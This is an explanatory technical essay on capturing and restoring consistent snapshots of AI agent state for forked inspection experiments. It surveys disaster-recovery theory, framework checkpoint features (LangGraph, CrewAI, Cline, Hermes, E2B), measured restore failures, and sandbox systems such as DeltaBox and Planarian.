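Companies faced this problem with ordinary business software before anyone had agents to restore. Many build an application out of microservices, small services run by separate teams, each with its own database. In *Consistent Disaster Recovery for Microservices*, Pardon, Pautasso and Zimmermann propose the "BAC theorem", for backup, availability and consistency, which states that when a company backs up an entire microservice architecture, "it is not possible to have both availability and consistency".

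In the theorem, availability means that clients can both read and update every service during the backup, so a read-only period counts as a loss of availability. Consistency means that a reference from one service's data to another's always points to data that exists. The theorem assumes that each service owns its data, that other services reach that data only through the owning service's interface, and that the services change independently.

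Pardon and colleagues give what they call an informal proof, which considers two cases. If the company backs up each service at a different time, an update that touches two services may fall before one backup and after the other, and the restored services will not match. In normal operation clients finish such updates and the mismatch disappears, but after a disaster the clients that were halfway through are gone and the update stays unfinished. If the company instead locks the whole application during the backups, the backups match, but clients cannot write while the lock is held.

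Pardon and colleagues also classify the damage by what is missing. In the shop, a note that refers to an order absent from the restored order database is a broken link. An order marked as refunded, with no surviving note about it, is orphan state, which is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong from outside. Missing state is the general term for a restored service that lacks events another service has recorded. Pardon and colleagues warn that when the outdated service catches up, it may repeat events with unwanted side effects, which here could mean a second 400-dollar refund.

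An agent's stores mostly fit the premise that services are independent. Different teams or companies run the stores, and the indexing job and the shop's staff write to them without coordinating with the harness. The premise about vanished clients also holds, because the indexing job that would have removed the stale vector at 10:00:30 does not run in the copy unless the inspector starts it.

The premise about availability is weaker. A single agent with private stores writes nothing while its model chooses the next action, so a pause at that moment causes little disruption, and the owners can have both availability and consistency. When many sessions share a memory store, there may be no moment without writes.

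The proof also leaves out options that Pardon and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the same article. The company can roll every service back to the time of the oldest backup. They reject this for many applications because it loses later data, but the inspector wants to leave that data out, so the loss does not matter for a fork. The company can also use a distributed snapshot like Chandy and Lamport's, which does not stop the system. Pardon and colleagues object that real services mix message queues with direct web requests, and that making every service follow the algorithm would couple them all. That objection concerns independence more than availability. Pautasso's later version of the theorem, in the abstract of a talk published by HPI (2019), replaces availability with "full autonomy during normal operations", which makes the theorem easier to defend.

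The theorem's idea of consistency is too weak for inspection. In the refund-limit case, the tool and the order both exist, so every reference resolves, but the experiment is still spoiled. The suggested repairs are also designed for a business that has to reopen. Pardon and colleagues propose having a person recreate the missing record, using cached copies, or carrying on and accepting the gap. *Microservice Disaster Crash Recovery* (Manouvrier, Pautasso and Rukoz, 2020) goes further and defines a deliberately weak form of consistency across services. A business could accept any of these, but each would give the fork something that the original agent never had.

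### Putting everything in one store

Pardon and colleagues' simplest advice is to keep related data in the same database, so that one backup covers it. AgentFS applies this to agents. In *The Missing Abstraction for AI Agents*, Enberg and Costa describe their system as a file system, a key-value store for the agent's state and a log of tool calls, all in one SQLite-compatible database file. The owner takes a snapshot by copying the file.

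SQLite's documentation warns that copying a database file in the middle of a transaction can capture some old and some new content, and the copy may be corrupt. Copying the main file without its write-ahead log can lose committed transactions. SQLite provides a backup interface and a command that writes out a clean copy, and it is also safe to copy the file when no transaction is in progress. AgentFS uses a compatible engine, so the same precautions presumably apply.

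SQLite's write-ahead mode also allows only one writer at a time, which is fine for one agent but less suitable for a busy team of agents. The SQLite file contains only what the agent stores through AgentFS, so it leaves out the shop's order database, its tool registry and the payment service. Turso, the company behind AgentFS, still labelled it beta software in May 2026.

Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds applications for its users, keeps separate stores and loads matching versions of them together. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for the database company Neon, describes how this works when a user previews an old checkpoint. Neon creates a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact timestamp, and Replit loads the matching Git commit and the agent's memory from that moment. Creating the branch is quick because it shares unchanged data with the original, and writes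 to it do not affect the live database. Neon recommends that other developers do the same and take a database snapshot every time the agent modifies the application.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores the files and the conversation but leaves the database as it is unless the user selects it under additional options. It never restores the production database, which requires a separate point-in-time restore. This is sensible, since undoing a change to a web page shouldn't erase a week of customers' orders. But an inspector who relies on the default gets the earlier code and conversation with the current data.

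### Pausing, log positions and clocks

Storage engineers use consistency groups to snapshot data that spans several disks. The storage system briefly holds back writes to all the disks in the group, takes the snapshots together and lets the writes continue. tianpan.co proposes the same for an agent's stores and notes that Amazon and the storage company NetApp already offer it for disks. The snapshots are crash-consistent, so they omit anything still in a program's memory. If the stores make full copies instead of quick snapshots, the pause lasts until the slowest copy finishes. Pardon and colleagues think coordinated backups will work for a few services but become impractical when many services refer to one another.

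The owners can also leave every store running and record each one's position under a single snapshot identifier. Snapshot 812 would then consist of the five markers in the table above, plus the model's name and settings. To restore it, the inspector returns each store to its marker. This supplies the shared record that tianpan.co found missing. It also preserves the index's lag, because the index's marker shows how far the index had been updated.

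The harness should read the index's marker before the notes' marker, because data flows from the notes to the index. Any change in the index at the first reading must have reached the notes by the second, so the restored index can be behind the notes but never ahead of them. It may still hold the vector of a note that someone has since deleted, as it did with the waiver, but not the vector of a note that the restored store has not yet received. Where data flows both ways, as between the harness and the notes, this method fails, and the harness has to read the markers when no tool call is under way.

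The main limitation is how long stores keep old versions. A snapshot becomes unusable as soon as any one store deletes the history behind its recorded position. Soto gives Neon's usual limit as seven days, Anthropic guarantees old versions in its memory stores for 30 days, and DSQL's row versions may be gone after five minutes. Stores that overwrite data in place, as a hand-edited tool registry may, keep no earlier version to restore.

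If all the clocks were accurate, a single timestamp could replace the list of markers. Amazon's DSQL does this within one system. Its machines have clocks accurate to microseconds, with known error bounds, and every read in a transaction uses the same timestamp. If a storage server has not yet received all the commits up to that timestamp, the read waits until it has. The result cannot change after that, because the component that approves commits guarantees that it will not approve one with a timestamp earlier than any it has already passed.

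Separate stores from separate companies give no such guarantee, but a bound on their clock error is still useful. Suppose every store's clock is within e of the true time, and the inspector restores each store to 9:59:59 by its own clock. If no store has a write stamped within e of 9:59:59, then every write in the copies happened before that moment and every write left out happened after it. With a bound of 50 milliseconds, the inspector needs a tenth of a second without writes. Such a gap is easy to find in one agent's run, where the model often takes seconds to choose an action. An order database that dozens of people use all day may never have one, and the inspector would then have to look for a gap in just the writes that concern this customer.

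## What current agent checkpoints save and how often they restore mismatched state

Most owners rely on the snapshots their agent framework or hosting company provides, usually called "checkpoints", rather than assembling one from five stores by hand. Each product includes different state in its snapshots. Wu and colleagues examined 12 of these products and sorted them by what a restore mainly brings back: the framework's own records, the files in a project folder, or a whole sandbox.

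### Snapshots of the framework's records

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an agent as a graph whose nodes are operations such as a model call or a tool call. Nodes that run at the same time form one "super-step". According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a snapshot after every super-step, with the current values of the graph's state (typically the conversation and intermediate results) and the names of the nodes due to run next. A setting controls when LangGraph writes the snapshot to storage. In "sync" mode, it writes the snapshot before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step runs, so a crash can lose a snapshot. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends, so an inspector can't go back to an earlier point.

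The checkpoint doesn't include the agent's files or running programs. It also leaves out long-term notes, which LangChain recommends keeping in separate "stores" that many conversations can share. If the shop's agent ran on LangGraph and kept its notes in such a store, an inspector who restored the snapshot from before 10:00:00 would get the conversation as it was then but the current notes, including "refund done".

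LangGraph can also fork from an old snapshot. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, the owner passes changed values to the snapshot, and LangGraph creates a new one that branches from it and leaves the original history intact. Every later node then runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services, so a fork with a live payment tool could pay the customer again. LangGraph also merges new data into some values instead of replacing them, so an inspector who supplies a conversation without the waiver note may find the note still there.

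CrewAI, another framework, divides work into tasks for a crew of agents and by default saves a snapshot each time a task finishes. The owner can set it to save after every model call instead, which creates many more files. A snapshot includes the configuration, the agents' memory, the original inputs, the outputs of finished tasks and the history of events. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the error and the run continues, so the snapshot an inspector wants may not exist.

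CrewAI's documentation lists what a restore does not bring back, including some callbacks (functions that run when a task finishes, for example) and any guardrail written as a function. A guardrail is a check on a task's output. If the shop had written one that rejects refunds above 500 dollars, a restored crew would run without it unless someone put it back, and an inspector testing how large a refund the agent will approve would get the wrong answer.

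### Snapshots of project files

Agents that edit code often save the project's files instead. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, copies them into a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the project's own. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, it does this by default after every tool call.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, also uses a shadow repository but saves much less often. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the feature is now off unless the user turns it on. Hermes then takes a snapshot before the agent writes a file or runs a shell command that Hermes recognises as destructive, at most once per folder in each turn. If the agent changes the same folder several times in one turn, Hermes saves only the state before the first change. By default, Hermes leaves out files over 10 megabytes, keeps at most 20 snapshots per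 project, and takes none when the agent's commands run in a container.

Neither Cline nor Hermes saves running programs, and both can restore files that don't match the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. After a files-only restore, the conversation can still refer to code that no longer exists. Hermes restores the files but undoes only one turn of the conversation, even if the chosen snapshot is several turns old.

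Hermes's restore now skips any file whose contents differ from what the agent's file tools last wrote, a behavior that Wu and colleagues do not describe. This protects the user's own edits, but the restore apparently also skips files that the agent changed through shell commands, so a restored folder can contain files from two different moments. The "--all" option forces a full restore.

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, is closer to what an inspector needs. According to its *Checkpointing* documentation, restoring a snapshot returns the files and the conversation together and proposes the pending tool call again, which the user can run, change or ignore. This feature is also off by default.

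### Snapshots of the whole sandbox

E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, saves both files and memory, so a restored copy has the same programs running with the same data loaded. It briefly pauses the sandbox to copy it. E2B doesn't schedule snapshots, so the owner's program has to request each one. E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a single call that takes a snapshot and starts up to 100 independent copies from it. The pause lasts longer the more the disk has changed since the previous snapshot, and it cuts every open connection. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter version that saves no memory, so the sandbox reboots from its disk when the owner resumes it.

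A sandbox snapshot includes the conversation only if the harness stores it in the sandbox. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps the session log elsewhere, so in a similar setup, E2B's snapshot would hold the agent's files and programs but not the context that led to its decision.

Hosting companies also use "fork" for different operations. A fork of a running Vercel sandbox starts from its latest saved state, not its live memory (Codina Segura, Lienard et al., 2026, *Vercel Sandbox supports forking*), so an inspector may get an earlier state than the one they wanted. At Sail, which calls its sandboxes Sailboxes, a copy normally continues with the original's memory and files. If the original has a storage volume attached, however, both sandboxes read and write the same files on that volume, so running the copy can alter the evidence the fork was meant to preserve.

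Experiments that fork agents don't always copy the whole sandbox either. *RippleCP* (2026), a counterfactual experiment on coding agents, saves the project's files and what the agent can see but leaves out running processes and tool sessions. Its harness rebuilds the agent's view from the saved transcript.

### Why a faithful restore can still be wrong

In Wu and colleagues' model, a snapshot covers some set K of the agent's parts. Everything beyond the agent system, such as remote services and other people's records, forms the outside world, W. Suppose the owner takes a snapshot at time t_c and restores it at a later time t_r. The agent then resumes from a mixture:

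- every part in K, in its state at t_c;
- every part outside K, in whatever state it happens to be in, which may be its current state, an older one or a fresh start;
- the outside world as it is at t_r.

The payment service belongs to W, and so does any database that the restore leaves alone.

Each part may come back exactly as its owner saved it, and the combination may still be one that never existed. Wu and colleagues define five ways this can go wrong, named here in plainer terms than theirs:

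1. Missing internal state. The rest of the task depends on a part outside K, and that part comes back in a different state from the one it had at t_c. It may be newer, because it kept running, or older, because it restarted from scratch.
2. Inconsistent saved state. The snapshot covers the parts, but one of them reflects an event whose cause is missing from another, so they fail the test of causal consistency. An agent's conversation might record that the tests passed, while the restored files date from before the fix.
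3. Changed external state. Let Γ(s, W) equal 1 if the judgements and assumptions in a saved state s hold in the outside world W, and 0 if they do not. The failure occurs when Γ was 1 at t_c and is 0 at t_r. For example, a restored list of current employees may include someone who has since left.
4. Divergent re-execution. An event consists of an operation and the chance factors that settle its result, such as the model's sampling or a service's answer. After the restore, the same operation runs with different chance factors and ends differently in a way that matters, and nothing ties the new result to approvals or checks carried over from the original run.
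5. Forgotten external effect. An action after t_c changes the outside world. The restore erases the agent's record of the action, but the change remains. The agent may repeat the action or lose track of what it did. An agent that requests a new cloud password and crashes before noting it down will request another, and the first will stay valid with nobody keeping track of it.

### How often it happened

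To count these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks under each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. Terminal-Bench supplied 241 of the tasks, which cover command-line work such as programming and system configuration. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved an operating system, a database or a simulated household. In each execution, the researchers picked one saved snapshot at random, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and re-ran the relevant later steps.

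Four AI agents did the analysis in sequence. The first ran the task and recorded it, the second reconstructed the events and what each depended on, and the third applied a rule for each type of failure to list suspected failures. The fourth restored the snapshot and checked whether those failures had happened. The table combines both sets of tasks and shows the number of executions in which each type of failure occurred at least once.

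| Framework (347 executions each) | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved state | Changed external state | Divergent re-execution | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All 1,735 | 1,166 (67%) | 489 (28%) | 198 (11%) | 1,174 (68%) | 40 (2%) |

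LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records together at a natural pause, so those records agree with one another, but they leave out the files that most of these tasks were about. Hermes and Cline save the files, but this reduced missing state only a little. Their restored files also often came from a different moment than the conversation, a problem the other frameworks did not have. E2B copies everything in the sandbox at once and had neither missing nor mismatched state.

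E2B's two zeros depend on the researchers' setup. E2B takes no snapshots by itself, so they requested one after every tool call. An owner who took snapshots less often would have fewer points to restore. The zero for missing state also would not apply to an owner whose harness runs outside the sandbox and saves its conversation separately. Although E2B's copies were complete, they still ended differently on re-execution in 175 of 347 cases.

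CrewAI's zero count for changed external state is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything external. But elsewhere in the paper they say that it saved after each completed task, which matches CrewAI's documentation. The high count for divergent re-execution suggests that much work came after the snapshot, but it does not show which description is right.

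### How much the counts can bear

"Failure" is a broad term here because the pipeline treated a piece of state as relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Some of the agents in the 1,166 cases of missing state might therefore have finished their tasks anyway.

AI agents did the labelling, so the researchers checked it by labelling every case by hand. The pipeline found 99.9% of the real failures, and 98.7% of the failures it reported were real. It was weakest on missing state, where 3.4% of its reports were false alarms (about 40 of 1,166), and on forgotten external effects, where it missed a tenth of the real cases. The people who checked the labels also wrote the definitions, so the comparison shows only that the pipeline applied those definitions correctly. Another team might have defined "relevant" differently.

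Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the 2% figure for forgotten external effects is weak evidence about agents like the shop's. Most of the tasks involved local files, test databases and simulated rooms, and few made lasting changes through an outside service.

Evidence from agents that do use such services is less systematic but suggests a larger problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) collected at least 45 reports of repeated or leftover tool effects across 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Claude Code. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports come from public forums and bug trackers, and not all involve a restore. For example, one CrewAI user complained that the crew ran twice every time it was called.

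Zheng and colleagues also tested this directly, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. They restored the agent to a point just before it made a transfer. All 10 restored runs produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of 10 runs without a restore. The bank could recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. The sample was small and covered only one model, but a difference of ten to none is unlikely to be due to chance. Both research teams showed in test environments that attackers can exploit mismatches like these.

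### Words that change meaning and effects that nobody records

Wu and colleagues found that the wording of the agents' saved state was one source of changed external state. Across all the executions, they counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on when or where they are read. The most common were "now" (222 occurrences), "current state" (178) and "this environment" (87). If the shop's agent had written "the return window is open now" in its conversation, the sentence would be unchanged after a restore a month later and might well be false. The researchers recommend saving exact times, versions and names instead.

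They also tested whether careful ordering could prevent forgotten effects. If an agent acts before saving, a crash between the two steps can leave a payment without a record, and if it saves first, the crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened. The researchers built 96 small workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 resource changes) and wrote each in both orders. They caused a failure between the two steps and had the framework resume from its latest snapshot. An effect was repeated or skipped in 90 of the 96 workflows when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it saved first.

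Every test put the crash in the worst possible place, so these figures do not measure how often real agents run into the problem. But neither order protects an agent when a crash falls in the gap, so the protection has to come from outside the snapshot. For example, a payment service could refuse a second request with the same reference number, provided that the harness saves that number before the first attempt and does not let the model generate a new one for the retry.

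### What this means for a fork made for inspection

Wu and colleagues studied recovery. For an inspector's fork, which has no real work to finish, the five failures matter to different degrees.

Missing internal state and inconsistent saved state are the most serious problems, because the fork starts from a state the original agent was never in, and a stand-in for the payment service cannot fix that. In the four frameworks that save less than a whole sandbox, 1,166 of 1,388 executions (84%) had missing state, so an inspector using their built-in checkpoints will usually have to save other parts separately, from the same point in the run.

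Changes in external state make a fork unreliable if it reads live services. This problem is probably worse for inspectors than the 198 cases suggest, because the researchers reset their test services before each task and restored the snapshots within the same test environment, so most changes came from the agent's own run. The shop's inspector arrives a day later, after staff have edited orders and lowered the refund limit. Giving the fork recorded answers, or a copy of the order database from 10:00:00, avoids most of these mismatches. Expressions such as "now" also need a clock set to the original time.

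Forgetting an external effect is dangerous in recovery, but an inspector wants the fork to have no record of the refund, because the agent had none at 9:59:59. The missing record causes trouble only if the fork can reach the real payment service, where it might issue the refund again or look up the customer's account and find a refund it has no record of making.

The inspector should not try to prevent divergent re-execution, because a fork with a changed input must be able to act differently. But Wu and colleagues changed nothing in their re-runs and still got a different outcome that mattered in 1,174 of 1,735 executions. They re-ran each suspected case three times and apparently counted it if any re-run diverged, so the rate for a single re-run is lower, though probably still high enough to make a single pair of forks weak evidence.

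## Capturing files, processes and remote services together

Of the five systems that Wu and colleagues tested, only E2B restored everything in the sandbox, by copying the whole sandbox at once. Such a copy can take a second or more, and it leaves out anything outside the sandbox, such as the payment service. Several systems from 2026 can copy the sandbox quickly enough to do so after every tool call. One of them, Planarian, also tracks what the agent has changed in remote services.

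### Copy-on-write file snapshots

A copy-on-write snapshot takes almost no time because it copies nothing at first. The file system freezes the existing files and writes every later change to a new, empty layer on top. When a program edits a file, the system copies that file, or only the edited part of it, into the new layer. To make a fork, the system puts another empty layer on the same frozen files. Two forks share everything that neither has changed.

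*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system of this kind called BranchFS. To find a file, BranchFS looks in the fork's layer, then in the layers the fork descends from, and finally in the original folder. When a fork deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker in the fork's layer that hides any copies in the other layers or the original folder. If the shop's agent keeps its notes as files, the inspector can delete the waiver note in one fork and keep it in the control fork. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000.

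The separation is incomplete. Wang and Zheng note that a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can point to a file outside the branch that BranchFS does not copy. A fork that writes through such a link may change a file that the original also uses, so the inspector should check for these links before running anything.

### Saving running programs

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that stops a group of processes, writes their memory and their list of open files to disk, and can later rebuild them so that they continue from the same point. After a full save, later saves can include only the pages of memory that have changed, because Linux marks each page that a program writes to. Even so, according to *DeltaBox*, a save takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

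Linux can also duplicate a running process with a call named fork. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a page only when one of the two writes to it. The call takes about a millisecond, but the duplicate has to stay in memory. Fork is also unsafe for a program that runs several threads (parallel strands of work), because Linux copies only the thread that makes the call, and a lock held by another thread would stay locked in the duplicate.

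### How DeltaBox pairs files with memory

A program restored with a later version of its files may look for files that have moved or rely on contents that have changed. DeltaBox, a sandbox built mainly by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, saves process state and files together. In its builders' measurements, a coding agent searching for a solution changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files in each step, so a snapshot that saves only the changes stores much less data than a full copy.

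DeltaBox takes a snapshot when the agent's process has finished an action and is waiting for its next command. The process duplicates itself, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. Meanwhile, DeltaBox freezes the current file layer and adds an empty one, which Linux's standard layered file system cannot do while programs have files open. The checkpointing tool CRIU then writes a second copy of the process to disk in the background. To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the old file layers and duplicates the template. The restored process receives no commands until both steps are done, so it never acts on the wrong files.

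The version of *DeltaBox* for a conference in November 2026 includes these average times, all measured on the same recorded runs of coding tasks:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms from a template, 9.29 ms from disk |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another sandbox that copies whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
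| Copying the project folder once and re-running every command | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the model's answer, so the agent did not have to stop for it. Simpler methods can be slow. In *RippleCP*, archives of the files and transcript, without running processes, took an average of 4.38 seconds to create and 9.69 seconds to restore, though on different tasks.

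Part of DeltaBox's advantage comes from weaker separation between forks. E2B gives each fork its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs many forks inside one. The forks share that machine's operating system and any files outside the task's project folder, which DeltaBox neither saves nor restores. An agent that writes to a shared temporary folder could therefore pass information from one fork to another.

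An inspector gains more from fast saving than from fast restoring. Starting 100 forks one after another at 425 milliseconds each takes about 43 seconds, much less than the model needs to answer. But a snapshot from just before 10:00:00 exists only if the owners were already saving one after every tool call, and few owners would accept a one-second pause each time.

The owners would also have to turn off snapshot deletion so that an inspector could still use the snapshots the next day. DeltaBox serves agents that search by trying many solutions and returning to earlier points, so it can delete snapshots that the search can no longer reach. It may also drop templates to save memory, in which case a restore has to start from disk.

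### The terminal session

Many agents work by typing commands into a shell, the program that runs commands in a terminal. An agent may change folders, activate a software environment and set a variable, and its later commands depend on all of these. The shell keeps these settings in memory, so a snapshot of files alone loses them. The snapshot must also save the shell's process, and the restore must bring back both the process and the terminal device it is attached to.

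*Waypoint* (2026) describes a system from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, that saves all of these. The system combines file layers and CRIU with a shell that stays open between commands. The lab released it with StateFork, a common interface that lets an agent run in Docker or Podman containers, in a virtual machine or on Waypoint without changes to the agent's code. Researchers can also use StateFork to compare snapshot methods using the same agent.

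DAPLab did this on Terminal-Bench. The baseline ran the agent 20 times from a clean start and took the best attempt on each task, which solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. The other versions used one search method that saved states and went back to them:

- Docker, which saved only files, did about as well as the baseline.
- Podman with CRIU, which saved files and process memory but lost the terminal session, did worse.
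- Waypoint, which saved all three, matched the baseline in under 10 minutes and went on to exceed it.

Surprisingly, saving more state than Docker gave a worse result. DAPLab blames slower saving and the missing terminal session, which it says confused the agent. The comparison does not separate the two causes, and Waypoint's own builders ran it, but the second explanation is plausible. An agent that gets back only its files starts with fresh programs and a fresh shell that are consistent with each other, while one that gets back files and memory may assume its old session is still open when it is not. A nearly complete snapshot can therefore be a worse starting point for an inspector than a clearly partial one.

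### When files are enough

Some agents don't need their processes saved. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets conditions under which an operator can discard a sandbox between actions and rebuild it from files. The conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, and all lasting changes must go into designated folders. Each action must run as a new process that ends completely, and no later action may rely on a background service, an open connection, an open shell or data in a running interpreter. The shop's agent, which only looks up orders and pays refunds, would probably meet these conditions. If an agent breaks one, as when a coding agent starts a web server it will need later, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running.

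*Returning to Development States* (2026) tests what happens when a snapshot leaves something out. On one task, agents that started from a list of changed source files succeeded in all four runs. On another, the earlier work was stored in a warehouse database that the list did not include. New agents solved that task in none of five runs from a clean start, none of five from the list of changed files, and four of five from a full sandbox snapshot. Five runs from each starting point on one task is a small sample, but the cause is clear because the task's final check needed the database.

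### Planarian's snapshot, step by step

All of these systems stop at the edge of the sandbox. Guo and colleagues built Planarian to cover remote services too, without asking the services to take snapshots. Every call to a remote service passes through a program called the state proxy, which keeps the calls in a numbered sequence. A snapshot then goes as follows:

1. Planarian takes the exclusive lock, which it gets only once the running tool calls have finished and which holds back new ones.
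2. It freezes every process in the sandbox without ending any of them.
3. CRIU writes the processes' changed memory to disk. The processes stay frozen afterwards.
4. ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, takes a snapshot of the files.
5. The state proxy records its current position in the sequence of remote calls.
6. Planarian unfreezes the processes and marks the snapshot as committed. If any part failed, it marks the snapshot as pending and does not treat it as valid.

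Suppose the shop's agent keeps its notes as files in the sandbox and has made three remote calls by 9:59:59. The snapshot would hold the notes, the running programs and the number of remote calls made so far, 3. The payment at 10:00:04 would be call 4, and the change to the order database would be call 5. The snapshot does not hold the context, so an inspector has to save it separately during the same pause.

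To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and undoes the remote calls made since the snapshot, latest first. In the shop, it would undo call 5 and then call 4. Planarian then restores the files, and CRIU restores the processes last so that they cannot run before everything else is in place.

### Undoing a change to a database

Planarian undoes a remote call with a compensating action, which the proxy has to prepare while the original call runs. Guo and colleagues built this for databases that accept SQL, the standard language for querying and changing tables. When the agent sends a statement that changes data, the proxy surrounds it with two statements of its own. The first saves the rows that are about to change, called the pre-image. After the agent's statement has run, the other saves the keys of the rows it affected, called the post-image. Suppose the customer's order is number 7731:

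| Statement | Order 7731 afterwards | What the proxy saves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-image | Delivered, 0 dollars refunded | The row: 7731, delivered, 0 |
| The agent's update | Refunded, 400 dollars refunded | Nothing |
| Post-image | Refunded, 400 dollars refunded | The key: 7731 |

All three run as one transaction, so a crash cannot leave the change in place without the information needed to undo it. To roll back, the proxy restores the saved row, and the order again reads "delivered, 0". If the agent had instead added a row to a refunds table, the pre-image would contain nothing for it, so the proxy would find the row's key in the post-image and delete the row.

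The proxy blocks any call it cannot make reversible. Guo and colleagues' prototype supports only SQL operations, so it would presumably have blocked the payment at 10:00:04 and prevented the refund. To use Planarian, the shop's engineers would have to write a compensating action for payments themselves.

### What Planarian costs and what it assumes

Guo and colleagues recorded agents' runs, replayed them with a snapshot after every tool call, and compared the running time with that of runs without snapshots. Planarian added about 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks and under 3% on 16 build and configuration tasks. Full snapshots of the same container added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also had to undo remote changes, it added 3%, and each database call took about 1.3 times as long.

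The percentages are low partly because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, and Planarian does most of its work during that wait. They would be higher with a faster model or an agent that sends several calls in a row. Planarian also reduces the work needed after a restore. Linux marks all the memory as changed at that point, so CRIU would normally save everything again. Planarian clears the marks before the processes resume, which made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster on a program using 8 gigabytes of memory.

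The most important assumption is that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or write. This holds for a coding agent with its own test database, but it fails in the shop whenever staff edit an order. Suppose a staff member corrects the delivery address on order 7731 at 10:20 and the shop rolls the agent back at 10:30. If the proxy writes back the whole saved row, it also restores the old address.

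Without this assumption, the snapshot is also incomplete, because the number 3 records how far the agent had got but not the contents of the order table. After a rollback, the shop has today's orders minus the agent's changes, so the orders may still include changes other people have made since 9:59:59. To see the orders as they were then, the inspector needs an old version of the database.

### Money that has already left

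A rollback can return the order row exactly to its old value, but it cannot undo the payment. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has handed out. The survey models everything outside the system as one special process that never fails, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. Before the system sends this process a message, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem.

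In the shop, the harness should therefore save the payment request to durable storage before sending it at 10:00:04. If the harness crashes a moment later, its records will show that 400 dollars may have gone out, and it can check with the payment service before doing anything else. Saving the request first delays each payment slightly.

Inputs need similar care because the outside world may not be able to supply them again. Elnozahy and colleagues recommend saving each input before the program processes it, so that recovery can replay the run from a snapshot. This works only if the system can record every chance event, which for an agent includes the model's answers. A fork with a changed input needs new answers from the model, so exact replay is guaranteed only up to that point.

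The shop can compensate for the payment by charging the customer 400 dollars. A compensating action adds a new event to the history and leaves the old one in it, so the total is right but the customer's statement shows two transactions. The charge may also fail if the customer has spent the money, and any message announcing the refund has already arrived.

Developers can at least arrange compensation in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) lets a tool's description name the tool that undoes it, such as a cancellation tool for one that books flights. If the developer does not specify which details to pass to the second tool, a language model works them out. This saves developers effort, but if the model picks the wrong booking number, it could cancel somebody else's flight. Such arrangements are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory,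 found that 27 of 435 works have any means of rollback, and even fewer can undo an effect such as a payment.

Holding an action back until somebody approves it avoids having to undo it. Wang and Zheng call this effect gating and leave it for future work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which holding outside actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. An inspector can use a simpler version, because a fork's payment never needs approval. The held request already shows that the agent would pay, so the inspector can discard it. But the agent is still waiting for a reply, and the experiment has to stop there unless something else provides one.

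### Why a fork is harder than a rollback

A rollback involves one copy of the agent and one sequence of calls, so the proxy can undo the calls in reverse order. With a fork, two copies run at the same time and may both write to the same account.

Suppose the inspector starts two forks from the snapshot and lets both use the live order database. The control fork marks order 7731 as refunded. The fork without the waiver note then looks up the order, finds 400 dollars already refunded and declines to pay. The inspector might conclude that the missing note caused the refusal, when the control fork's refund caused it.

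Undoing the control's change afterwards does not help and can cause further damage. If the fork without the note had recorded a 150-dollar refund in the same row, restoring the control's saved row would set the total back to 0 and erase that refund. Each undo the proxy applies is correct for one sequence of calls, but is unsafe once another copy has written to the same row.

This is why Planarian disconnects a fork from any service that cannot branch its data. Disconnecting it protects the original, but the fork's tools can then return errors the original agent never saw. Those errors can spoil the test just as the lowered refund limit did, so the fork needs a substitute for the service.

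### Three stand-ins for a live service

| Stand-in | What the fork receives | Questions it can answer | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branch of the database | The real data from the chosen moment, under the database's real rules | What the agent would do after any lookup or update, and whether the database would have accepted it | Services that do not offer branches, such as the payment company |
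| Recorded answers | The replies from the original run | Whether the agent makes the same requests again, and which request is the first to differ | The first request that the original agent never made |
| A simulated service | Replies from a program that imitates the service | What the agent would do after a refusal, a delay or a smaller payment | Whether the real service would have replied that way |

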